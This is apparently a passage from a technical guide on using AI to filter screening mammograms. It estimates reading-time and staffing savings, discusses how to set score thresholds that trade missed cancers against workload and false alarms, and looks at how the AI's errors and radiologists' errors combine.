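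These figures also leave out interval cancers, which would raise both *p* and *m*. In the Norwegian data, closing 70% of exams leaves a queue with 19 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 exams, or 23 cancers per 1,000 if interval cancers are included. The lower figure is adequate for planning staff, since a cancer that nobody notices creates no work on the day, but it is not adequate for judging safety.

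Prevalence can rise even if the filter closes no cases. In the interim MASAI counts, there were 6.1 cancers per 1,000 exams, but radiologists encountered a cancer in 10.6 of every 1,000 readings, because the exams most likely to show cancer were each read twice. A programme that removes one reader should therefore apply the formula to readings rather than exams.

### How much reading time the filter saves

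In PRAIM's AI group, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for the rest. For every 100 exams, radiologists spent about 2,317 seconds on the 59.4 tagged normal and 2,720 seconds on the other 40.6. Closing the tagged exams without a radiologist reading them would have removed 46% of the reading time.

The average exam would then have taken 67 seconds instead of 50, a third longer. A manager who multiplied the number of exams left in the queue by the old average would schedule a quarter fewer hours than needed.

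The medians were much lower, at 16 seconds for tagged exams, 30 for those without a verdict and 99 for those that triggered the safety net. A few very long readings raise the means. The mean is still the right figure for planning staffing, because long readings also take up working time, although some of them only reflect interruptions.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) examined 441,276 Norwegian readings, the longest of which apparently lasted 4 hours and 47 minutes. Dropping the 0.6% that exceeded ten minutes cut the mean from 48 to 41 seconds and left the median at 25. A phone call adds as much time to an easy exam as to a hard one, so interruptions left in the data overstate the time saved by closing easy exams. Redoing the PRAIM calculation with medians gives a saving of 42%, though this is only a rough check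 because medians don't add up to a total.

The "normal" tag may bias the estimate the other way. If radiologists read exams faster because of the tag, those exams would take longer in a programme without AI, and closing them would save more than 46% of that programme's reading time. The saving could approach 59% only if easy exams normally took as long as the others.

A chest X-ray study helps separate the effect of easy cases from the effect of the AI's opinion. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital over four months. Software scored every X-ray, but these radiologists saw the results only in October and December, not in September and November. The analysis excluded readings longer than 51 seconds, which left 18,680 X-rays.

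| Software's result | Mean reading time, result hidden | Mean reading time, result shown |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| Any abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

In the months when radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, they read X-rays without a detected abnormality 5.3 seconds faster than the others, a difference that must come from the X-rays themselves. When they could see the results, the gap grew to 7.8 seconds, entirely because they read the X-rays without a detected abnormality faster. About two-thirds of the gap therefore came from the X-rays and one-third from seeing the AI's results. If the same split applied to PRAIM, tagged mammograms would take about 48 seconds to read without the tag, and closing them would save about 51% of reading time.

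That adjustment is rough because chest X-rays differ from mammograms and because the South Korean radiologists could choose which X-rays to read. The software found abnormalities in 37% of the X-rays they read with its results visible and in 45% of those they read with its results hidden. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have picked easier X-rays when the worklist showed the scores, much as some did in PRAIM.

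### When AI also speeds up reading

Many programmes will use AI both to filter the queue and to help with the remaining cases. Adding together the time saved by each would overstate the total, because AI assistance seems to save the most time on the cases that a filter would remove. In the South Korean study, AI cut the average reading time by 10%, from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. This saving would have disappeared if the hospital had filtered out the X-rays in which the AI detected no abnormality, because radiologists read the others no faster with AI.

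Mammography shows a similar but weaker pattern. In a Singapore reader study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, AI saved an average of 18.0 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11.1 seconds on those with cancer.

AI can speed up abnormal cases more if it also helps draft the reports. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival without AI, then after a four-week gap with a worklist sorted by urgency and a tool that drafted reports from the AI's findings. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising its report fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for critical ones. Only 28 of the X-rays were critical.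 Everyone also did the AI session second, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the images before.

Shin and colleagues discuss an earlier study that found the opposite effect. At health screening centres, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI, as normal X-rays took longer and abnormal ones took less time. They suggest that the different patients and an older version of the software may explain the contrast. A programme should therefore time its own reviewers on both normal and abnormal X-rays before it counts on any speed-up.

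The risk of counting savings twice also affects broader forecasts. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimates that AI could cut American radiologists' hours by 33% within five years (range 14% to 49%). The method sensibly divides the job into tasks, estimates AI's effect on each, and adds up the hours. But it assumes that if half of all mammograms need no human reading, interpretation time also falls by half. At PRAIM's mean reading times, the time saved would be about 37%. The model also treats different AI tools' effects as independent, so it applies the same 20% saving from AI-drafted reports whether or not a filter has already removed the easy cases.

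### Work after the first reading

Few of the exams that a filter closes would have led to a consensus meeting, a recall or a biopsy, so most of that work remains. The counts from PRAIM's AI group show how much of it would have been avoided if the software had closed the tagged exams.

| Work | All exams | Exams tagged normal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams to read | 260,739 | 154,891 | 59% |
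| Consensus meetings | 32,341 | 8,032 | 25% |
| Recalls | 11,603 | 1,905 | 16% |
| Biopsies | 2,843 | 82 | 3% |

The prevalence formula also works for these stages if recalls or consensus cases replace cancers in it. In the remaining queue, 23% of exams would have gone to a consensus meeting, compared with 12% before filtering, and 9.2% would have led to a recall, compared with 4.5%. A reader would see a much higher share of suspicious exams even though the programme as a whole recalled fewer women.

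The Norwegian workload study estimates how many hours these stages take. In 2024, the country's 16 breast centres had 70.7 radiologist positions and screened about 247,000 women. Hovda and colleagues assumed one minute for each reading, five minutes for a consensus discussion with an average of 2.5 radiologists, and an hour of one radiologist's time for each recall. They counted a working year as 180 days of seven hours.

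On these assumptions, reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. Consensus took another 2.9 person-years and recalls 6.2. The radiologists spent most of their remaining time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years, or about 4.5% of all radiologist time.

Because one recall takes as long as 60 readings, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel this saving. At 5.5%, recall work would grow by about 4.6 person-years, which is more than the saving. Current evidence suggests that even a rise to 4.9% is unlikely. If recalls rose by 14.8%, as they did in the Spanish trial AITIC, the rate would reach only 3.7%, and the extra work would use up a little over a quarter of the saving.

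The assumed reading time favors AI, because radiologists actually averaged 41 seconds per reading. At that speed, replacing one reader would save about 2.2 person-years, while each recall would still take an hour. Hovda and colleagues rounded the times up to allow for work that the logs don't record.

An earlier Norwegian model reached a similar conclusion. *An economic scenario analysis of implementing artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2025) estimates that cutting readings by 30–50% would save only 3–4% of the radiologist person-years at breast centres. At a running cost of €3 per exam, AI was unlikely to be cost-effective unless it also reduced interval cancers.

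If AI replaces a reader, the programme must also allow for more arbitration. Suppose two readers disagree on a share *r* of exams, and settling each disagreement takes as much time as *a* readings. Under double reading, each exam takes 2 + *ar* human readings on average. With AI as one reader, it takes 1 + *ar*′, where *r*′ is the new arbitration rate.

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 mammograms, arbitration rose from 3.3% of exams to 12.3%. If an arbitration takes as long as a reading, the workload falls from 2.033 to 1.123 readings per exam, a saving of 44.8%. If it takes four times as long, the saving is 30.0%. The saving also shrinks as more people arbitrate each exam. For the main workflow in the British *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*,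 it was 31% with one arbiter, 25% with two and 19% with three.

Two other British simulations counted each arbitration as five readings. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found 46% fewer initial readings but only 32% less reader time across five screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 40% saving, although its own counts give about 34% at that weight.

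### A staffing calculation to copy

The example below is for a programme that screens 100,000 women a year with two readers per exam and wants to close low-scoring exams. It uses PRAIM's reading times and Norway's rates and times for consensus and recall. A manager should replace these with local figures.

1. Estimate the share of exams that the filter will close. PRAIM's software tagged 57%, but some exams don't suit the software, for example because the woman has breast implants or the images are incomplete. The British prospective evaluation lost 10% of exams this way. Allowing for that, the filter closes 0.9 × 57% = 51.3% of exams, which leaves 48,700 to read.
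2. Forecast the prevalence. If the exams that the software can't process contain cancer as often as the others, the prevalence among exams still to be read rises from about 6 to about 13 per 1,000.
3. Calculate the reading hours. At an average of 51 seconds per reading, two readers spend 2,836 hours on all the exams. The closed exams account for 51,300 × 2 × 39 seconds, or 1,112 hours, leaving 1,724.
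4. Add back time for checking closed exams. One reader looking at 5% of them needs about 28 hours.
5. Add consensus and recalls. Each consensus case takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time, and each recall takes an hour.
6. Divide the total by 1,260, the number of working hours in a Norwegian person-year.

The table compares three forecasts. The favourable one assumes 19% fewer consensus meetings and 15% fewer recalls, as Eisemann and colleagues simulated for closing tagged exams. The middle one leaves both unchanged. The cautious one assumes that recalls rise by 15%, roughly as in AITIC, and that the remaining exams take 20% longer to read, for instance because reviewers tire. The 20% is an assumption for stress-testing the plan.

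| Radiologist hours per year | Before filtering | Favourable | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2,836 | 1,724 | 1,724 | 2,069 |
| Checking closed exams | 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Consensus | 1,500 | 1,209 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Recalls | 3,200 | 2,720 | 3,200 | 3,680 |
| Total | 7,536 | 5,681 | 6,452 | 7,277 |
| Person-years | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

The filter closes just over half of the exams in all three forecasts, but total screening work falls by 25%, 14% or 3%. If the law requires one radiologist to read each low-scoring exam, the filter removes only one of the two readings, and the time saved in step 3 falls from 1,112 hours to 556. The checks in step 4 are then unnecessary.

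The first step needs recent data. In a live test at two London screening services, Kelly and colleagues chose the AI's threshold using exams from 2016. When they ran the software on new exams in 2023, without showing readers its results, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other. Both rates were above target, and the researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks. A manager can run the filter this way for several weeks before setting the rota, and should keep spare reading hours for the first months of live use. Technical faults can also add to the queue. In the British prospective evaluation, an old software error kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI.

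## Setting the score thresholds

The score threshold determines the share of exams that the AI closes without human review, which a staffing forecast takes as given. It also determines how many cancers are among those exams. Bernstein and colleagues offer a way to choose a threshold from a programme's own records. Of their 114,229 American mammograms, 864 were from women diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. Radiologists working without a filter had recalled 716 of these women and cleared the other 148.

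The method uses four measures:

- The caseload reduction rate is the share of all exams that the filter closes.
- The gross false omission rate is the share of closed exams that have cancer.
- The net false omission rate counts only those cancers in closed exams that radiologists had caught.
- The adjusted net false omission rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining queue because they have fewer exams to read.

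The paper compares two thresholds on the score from Mirai, the risk model.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams closed | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers in closed exams | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining queue | 129 | 66 |

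False omission rates look reassuring at almost any threshold because breast cancer is rare. If the filter closed every exam, the gross rate would still be only 0.76%. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 increases lost cancers almost fivefold, from 0.26 to 1.23 per 1,000 women screened, but the net rate little more than doubles because the number of closed exams, its denominator, also grows. A limit on lost cancers per 1,000 women screened is therefore harder to misread than a limit on the false omission rate.

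Other filters would lose fewer cancers. At a threshold of 0.10, Mirai closes 56% of exams and loses 10.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught. The software in the German PRAIM study tagged a similar share of exams as normal, and those exams contained only 1.6% of the detected cancers. Mirai also used only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists had tomosynthesis for some women. Bernstein and colleagues present their numbers to illustrate the method and don't recommend a threshold.

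### The price of closing more exams

At a threshold of 0.05, the filter saves 41,127 readings and misses 30 cancers, or about 1,370 readings saved per missed cancer. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 cancers, or about 400 readings saved per missed cancer. Measured in smaller steps, the number of readings saved per missed cancer falls steadily as the threshold rises.

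| Range of scores closed | Exams | Caught cancers lost | Readings saved per lost cancer | False alarms avoided per lost cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02 | 11,287 | 2 | 5,644 | 297 |
| 0.02–0.05 | 29,840 | 28 | 1,066 | 66 |
| 0.05–0.10 | 22,800 | 45 | 507 | 37 |
| 0.10–0.20 | 21,293 | 66 | 323 | 26 |
| 0.20–0.30 | 10,859 | 64 | 170 | 16 |

A programme should judge a threshold more by the readings saved per lost cancer in the last increase than by the average. A threshold of 0.05 saves an average of 1,370 readings per lost cancer, but that average depends mostly on the very lowest scores. Raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.05 saves only 630 readings per lost cancer, and the final step to 0.20 saves 238. A programme that would not accept one more lost cancer to save 630 readings should stop at 0.04.

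These estimates are rough at low scores because there are few cancers to count. With 30 lost cancers at scores up to 0.05, chance alone means the true average could be anywhere between about 960 and 2,000 readings per lost cancer. The harm from each lost cancer also depends on how much the tumour grows before doctors find it, but the paper's main counts treat small in situ cancers and large invasive ones alike.

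### Whether better reading could make up the losses

At a threshold of 0.05, radiologists could make up for the cancers the filter loses by catching 23% of those they had missed in the remaining queue. From 0.12 upward, including at 0.20, no improvement would be enough. At 0.12, the filter closes 61% of exams and loses 93 cancers, while the remaining queue contains only 91 that radiologists had missed.

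Bernstein and colleagues calculated the adjusted rate for four assumed levels of improvement, each of which permits a different threshold.

| Share of missed cancers that radiologists newly catch | Highest threshold with no net loss | Exams closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

The paper's main result, 36% fewer exams with no additional missed cancers, comes from the 30% row, which assumes a hypothetical 30% improvement by radiologists. If radiologists do not improve, even the threshold of 0.02 misses two additional cancers.

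Some missed cancers also did not show on the images, so better reading could not have caught them. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged 19 to be truly negative and nine to have only faint, non-specific signs. The other 18, or 39%, had signs that a reader could reasonably have acted on. That share is probably higher in the queue left after AI filtering, because cancers with low AI scores were more often invisible. But the radiologists knew that each woman had cancer, which makes signs easier to see. An improvement of 50% or 70% therefore looks optimistic, and even 30% would require radiologists to catch a large share of the visible cancers.

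The improvement may also depend on the threshold. A filter that closes a fifth of exams gives radiologists little relief, so it may bring little improvement. A programme therefore can't assume the same percentage improvement at every threshold. Extra vigilance could also raise false alarms, which the adjusted rate doesn't include. Bernstein and colleagues propose an experiment in which the same radiologists read a set of exams without AI and then with filters at several thresholds. A regulator could use the measured improvement to set the threshold at the point of no net loss.

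### How selection distorts readers' results

Removing cases from the queue is enough to change radiologists' measured accuracy on the rest. The same counts show how far this accuracy can differ from the whole programme's. Every row below uses the same readings.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All exams, no filter | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| Remaining queue at 0.05 | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| Whole programme at 0.05 | 79.4% | 94.1% |
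| Remaining queue at 0.20 | 89.7% | 88.1% |
| Whole programme at 0.20 | 66.6% | 97.0% |

At a threshold of 0.20, sensitivity is seven points higher in the remaining queue than for all exams, but the programme as a whole finds 575 of the 864 cancers, down from 716 without the filter. Specificity falls in the remaining queue because radiologists had recalled 11.9% of the healthy women there, compared with 6.8% of those whose exams the filter closed. It rises for the programme as a whole because the filter prevents the false recalls among the exams it closes.

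The whole-programme figures still show a trade-off in which one kind of error becomes less common and the other more common. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that this is unavoidable when a simulation reuses old readings. Deciding whether the trade-off is worthwhile requires measuring both kinds of error on a common scale.

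### Youden's index and its hidden price

Researchers often avoid that decision by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Bernstein and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.20 this way, calculating the index for the filter alone. At that threshold, Mirai sends 74% of the cancers to radiologists and closes 75% of the healthy exams.

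The index treats both errors equally only if half of the people tested have the disease, as Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, although its inventor described it in 1950 as treating them equally. The index adds two percentages, one calculated from the exams with cancer and the other from the exams without. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, one cancer is 1/864 of all cancers, and 131 healthy exams are the same fraction of the 113,365 exams without cancer. Maximising the index therefore counts one cancer in a closed exam as equal to 131 healthy exams sent to reviewers. In general the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence.

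The ratio of 131 to 1 is less cautious than it sounds, because the filter's "false positive" is only a healthy exam that a radiologist still has to read. At Norway's planning figure of one minute per reading, the index keeps closing exams as long as each additional missed cancer saves at least about two hours and ten minutes of reading time. Few programmes would choose that trade-off if someone stated it. Bernstein and colleagues call the 0.20 threshold "mathematically optimal" in their abstract, but it is optimal only for someone who accepts that trade-off.

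The relative weight that Youden's index gives to missed cases and false alarms also changes with prevalence. In Smits's example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, one with 25% prevalence and the other with 75%. The index selects the same threshold in both, but one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms in the first group and only a third of a false alarm in the second. If the relative weight of the two errors had been fixed, the best threshold would have differed between the groups. Smits warns against using the index by default, but accepts that a heavy weight on missed cases can suit screening for a rare disease.

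### Weighing a missed cancer against a false alarm

Decision theory makes the costs explicit. The expected cost of a threshold is the number of each kind of error multiplied by its cost, less the benefits of correct decisions, and the best threshold has the lowest total. For a filter that closes exams, the rule is easiest to apply one step at a time. Raising the threshold is worthwhile if

*L* × (caught cancers lost) < *R* × (readings saved) + *F* × (false alarms avoided)

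Here *L* is the penalty for missing a cancer that radiologists would have caught, *R* is the penalty for one reading, and *F* is the penalty for one false alarm. Only their ratios matter, so a programme doesn't have to express them in money.

Fan and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, compare *L* with *F* and leave out reading time. They infer the ratio from radiologists' behaviour. A radiologist who recalls more women finds more cancers, but each further cancer brings more false alarms than the one before. If experienced radiologists stop at the right point, the number of false alarms they accept to find the last cancer shows how many they think it is worth. An earlier study estimated this number at 162 for American screening, give or take 14%. Fan and colleagues estimated 111 from European data.

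If avoiding 162 false alarms is worth one lost cancer, only the first row of the table is acceptable. Closing exams with scores up to 0.02 avoids 297 false alarms per lost cancer, while the next row avoids only 66. The filter would then close about 10% of exams, but the first row includes only two lost cancers, too few to be sure that even this threshold is acceptable. Counting the reading time saved makes little difference. If a recall takes as long as 60 readings, as in the Norwegian workload model, the 1,066 readings saved per lost cancer in the second row are worth about 18 more false alarms, which brings its total to 84, still well below 162.

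Dutch data imply a very different ratio. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) uses 40,829 ratings from 21 radiologists, who marked how suspicious each exam looked on a sliding scale during ordinary work. It estimates from these ratings what a stricter or looser standard would have found. Flagging five more women per 1,000 would find 0.14 more cancers, with about 35 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Flagging five fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers and avoid about 18 false alarms for each one missed. If the Dutch standard is right, finding one more cancer is worth between about 18 and 35 false alarms.

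By that measure, the American filter could close every exam scoring up to 0.10, and perhaps up to 0.20. The same table can support closing 10% of exams or 75%, depending on whose judgement sets the ratio. Dutch programmes shouldn't necessarily use high thresholds, though, because Dutch radiologists recall so few women that a filter there would avoid far fewer false alarms.

Bernstein and colleagues object that such ratios are hard to define and even harder to justify economically or ethically. They are right about the difficulty, but any programme that sets a threshold accepts a ratio, whether or not it states one. A programme that chooses 0.20 accepts that the last step to that threshold misses one more cancer in return for avoiding 238 readings and 24 false alarms. It is better to discuss that trade-off with clinicians and patients before launch than to discover it afterwards.

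Fan and colleagues applied their ratio to two published simulations. In the American simulation, closing 19.3% of exams lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%, which left the weighted result almost exactly the same. Closing half of the exams made it clearly worse. In the Norwegian simulation, closing 30%, 50% and 70% of exams lowered the weighted result by about 2%, 3% and 11%.

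They consider the 11% drop relatively small given the huge saving in reading. But their scale sets zero at a programme that recalls nobody, so the drop means losing about a tenth of the net benefit of screening. They also argue that the simulated result is a lower limit, since radiologists who adjust to the higher prevalence could do better. That holds only if adjusting improves their performance and the harder caseload does not tire them.

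A programme can also express the rule as a probability. According to *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, if a missed case is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, the threshold for intervening is a risk of 1/(*k* + 1). A programme willing to read 1,000 healthy exams to catch one cancer would close exams whose chance of a catchable cancer is below about 0.1%. The software's score seldom equals that chance. Of the 1,430 exams that Mirai scored between 0.19 and 0.20, eight had cancer, which is 0.6% rather than about 20%. The programme therefore has to use its own records to estimate the chance of a catchable cancer at each score.

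### Aiming for a fixed sensitivity

Some developers set a minimum sensitivity for the filter and accept whatever caseload reduction follows. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography* that a filter needs a more extreme threshold than software that assists a radiologist, because nobody will correct its misses. In their study, funded by the software's developer, Whiterabbit.ai, they chose a threshold to keep 99% of cancers in one set of exams and then tested it on others.

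| Test exams | Exams closed | False alarms avoided | Caught cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American set | 41.6% | 31.1% | 0 of 95 |
| Second American set | 19.5% | 11.9% | 0 of 322 |
| British set | 36.8% | 17.1% | 2 of 552 |

The filter kept nearly all the cancers for human review, but the reduction in caseload varied more than twofold between sets. It was smallest in the second American set, the only one whose exams had not been used to develop the software or choose the threshold. A hospital that buys a filter will also be using it on new exams, so it should expect its own reduction to differ from the published one.

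A fixed sensitivity is easy to explain and makes the accepted loss of cancers explicit, but it also implies an unstated trade-off between missed cancers and reviewers' workload. Verifying it takes many cancers, because even if the filter loses none of 95, the true loss could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a loss above 1%, a programme would need about 300 caught cancers with none lost, which at six per 1,000 exams means around 50,000 past exams. Smaller programmes will have to pool their records or accept a less certain threshold.

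### Fitting the threshold to reviewers' time

The number of available readers often determines the threshold. If the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study had time to read only half of their exams, the threshold would have to be about 0.08, and 56 of the cancers they had caught would be missed. According to the table, lowering the threshold to 0.07 would add 4,420 exams and recover ten of those cancers, one for every 442 extra readings, along with 326 false alarms. A manager can compare those results with the cost of hiring more readers, which is more useful than treating capacity as fixed.

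Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, set a Mirai threshold at an American hospital that serves many uninsured patients. They wanted to offer immediate reading and same-day tests to as many women as staff could handle, so they chose the score that marked the top 10% of past exams. In live use, it flagged 12.7%, or 525 of 4,145 women. An earlier study they mention planned to flag 14% and flagged 29%. If a filter closed the unflagged exams without human review, an error like the earlier study's would double the radiologists' queue.

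The programme found cancer in 25 women at screening, and 17 of them were among the 525 women flagged. The other eight had lower scores, and radiologists found their cancers in the ordinary queue. A threshold chosen to match staff capacity can therefore be safe for deciding which exams radiologists read first but unacceptable for closing exams without a radiologist reading them.

A threshold that keeps reviewers fully occupied causes delays. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who review AI output using a standard result from queueing theory. If reviewers are busy for a share *ρ* of their time, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*). This ratio is 4 when reviewers are busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait also grows with the average time per case and with how much that time varies. A capacity plan should therefore leave some time unfilled, especially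 as a filter lengthens the average case.

In the same model, reviewers under pressure rationally raise the level of risk at which they check a case, because time spent on one case delays all the others. Nobody has tested this prediction on screening programmes, but they could easily be tempted to raise a filter's threshold on busy days. Whether a woman's mammogram got a human reading would then depend on the length of the queue as well as the image. A programme can prevent this by keeping the threshold fixed and letting results take longer, up to a set limit.

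If the threshold is too low for the available staff, reviewers receive more cases than they can handle, and chance may determine which ones they reach. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which an algorithm's flag encourages people to request one of a limited number of places. In its example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting a place, and a flag raises that chance to 60%. Flagging the 40 people with the highest scores produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, ten stay empty, and it should flag 60 people instead. If it has only ten places and gives them out at random, less urgent requests displace more urgent ones, and it should flag 30.

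In simulations based on sepsis alerts at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A screening programme has the same problem when it offers scarce MRI appointments to women with high scores. The solution is simpler for ordinary reading, because staff can read the exams with the highest scores first, so any left at the end of the week are the least suspicious.

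### Adding an upper threshold

Decision referral adds an upper threshold above which the software recalls women automatically. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, this would have increased the total workload. Mirai scored 1,249 exams above 0.70, and radiologists had already recalled 204 of the 209 women in that group who had cancer. Recalling everyone in the group would have found the other five cancers but added 805 false alarms, or 161 for each extra cancer. It would have saved about 21 hours of reading and added about 810 hours of recall work at Norwegian rates. Even above 0.85, more than half of the exams showed no cancer. Reading a mammogram takes much less time than a recall, so automatic recall saves little work unless the software is almost always right about the exams it scores highest.

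An upper threshold is more useful after the radiologists' reading, for finding cancers that don't show on a mammogram. *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* (Ridley) describes a Swedish simulation on 7,364 women that used both a lower and an upper threshold. Closing the 60% of cases with the lowest scores missed none of the screen-detected cancers, closing 70% missed 0.3%, and closing 80% missed 2.6%. The programme would then offer an MRI scan to the women with the highest scores whom both radiologists had cleared.

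If the scans showed every tumour, offering them to the top 1% would reveal 24 of 200 later interval cancers and 48 of 347 cancers from the next screening round. Offering them to the top 5% would reveal 53 and 121, respectively. The first 1% would therefore yield 72 cancers, and each further 1% would add an average of about 25. The scans could make up for cancers lost at the lower threshold without relying on better reading, but they would need their own scanners and staff.

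When decisions at both ends of the score range draw on the same resource, a programme should set the two thresholds together. *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds* (Brentnall, Atakpa and colleagues, 2023) does this for breast screening in England, where the standard is a mammogram every three years. It allows intervals of one, three or four years and keeps the total number of screens the same. Over six years, a woman screened yearly has four more screens than the standard two, and a woman screened every four years has, on average, half a screen less. Moving eight low-risk women to four-year intervals therefore frees enough screens for one high-risk woman to be screened yearly.

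The best solution screened the 4% with the highest Mirai scores every year and the lowest 32% every four years. The model predicted 18 fewer advanced cancers (those that had spread to the lymph nodes) for every 1,000 diagnosed under the present schedule. Changing the assumptions did not change the thresholds, but the benefit ranged from about 5 to 31 per 1,000. The thresholds also stay the same if the software overstates everyone's risk by the same factor, because they depend only on the groups' relative risk. The same error can change which cases fall below a closing threshold set at an absolute level of risk.

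### Dense breasts and other subgroups

The same threshold can affect women differently. Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide tumours on a mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports on 200,000 Norwegian exams scored by the AI system Transpara. The scores were worse at ranking cancers above healthy exams when breasts were denser. The area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest. Interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 exams across the same groups.

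When the researchers counted only the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the AI's performance did not differ significantly with breast density. This suggests that closing low-scoring cases would produce a higher gross false omission rate among women with dense breasts, but the net rate might be similar. A filter could then do these women little additional harm, though many of their cancers would still go undetected, as they do in ordinary screening. These women may benefit more from an MRI scan than from a lower threshold, since a radiologist can't find a tumour that the mammogram doesn't show.

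The AI score alone does not identify all of these women. AJMC (2026) describes a study of a deep-learning risk model in which screening missed 0.2 cancers per 1,000 exams among women with low scores and less dense breasts, and 3.0 among those with high scores and dense breasts. The model was not significantly better than density at predicting which cancers screening would miss. Some women without cancer also get high scores. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* found dense breasts more often among high-scoring exams without cancer than among those with it, so healthy women with dense breasts may be more likely to stay in the queue.

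Bernstein and colleagues did not break down their results by density or age. A programme that breaks down its own results this way can apply the expected-cost rule to each group and set thresholds so that missing one more cancer would bring the same savings in every group. These thresholds may differ between groups. However, small groups rarely have enough cancers for a reliable estimate.

Density-specific thresholds depend on consistent density measurements, which are not yet available. In the Norwegian study, the software placed 3.3% of exams from Siemens machines and 6.7% of those from Hologic machines in the densest category, though differences between the women may explain part of the gap. It put the left and right breasts in different categories in 18.5% of exams. Until the measurements improve, a programme could have radiologists read every exam in which either breast falls in the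 densest category. This would exempt only a small share of exams from filtering, based on the Norwegian figures.

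## Checking whether the AI and the reviewers make different mistakes

A filter's thresholds usually leave people with the cases on which the AI is least reliable. This reduces errors only if people judge those cases better than the AI does. Reviewers with high overall accuracy may not, because both the software and the radiologist may miss a faint tumour in dense tissue. If the AI and the reviewers make different mistakes, combining their judgments can produce fewer errors than either would make alone, which researchers call complementarity.

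### A table of joint errors

A joint-error table is a two-by-two table that counts the cases where the AI and the reviewer were both right, only the AI was right, only the reviewer was right, or both were wrong. The invented example below shows these counts for two AI–reviewer pairs. In each pair, the AI and the reviewer judge the same 1,000 cases, and each gets 100 wrong.

| | Pair with similar errors | Pair with different errors |
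|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | 820 |
| Only the AI wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 20 |

A perfect rule would always choose the correct answer when either the AI or the reviewer was right, so only the cases in the bottom row would remain as errors. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 91% for the pair with similar errors and 98% for the other pair.

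A real referral rule misses some of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI refers the 300 cases it is least confident about, and these contain 80 of its 100 errors.

| | Pair with similar errors | Pair with different errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors on the 700 cases it settles | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer's errors on the 300 referred cases | 80 | 30 |
| Total errors | 100 | 50 |

Having the reviewer read 300 cases doesn't reduce errors in the pair where the AI and the reviewer make similar mistakes, but it halves them in the other pair. Errors fall in that pair because the reviewer makes fewer than the AI on the referred cases (30 against 80), and the AI makes fewer than the reviewer on the cases it decides (20 against 70).

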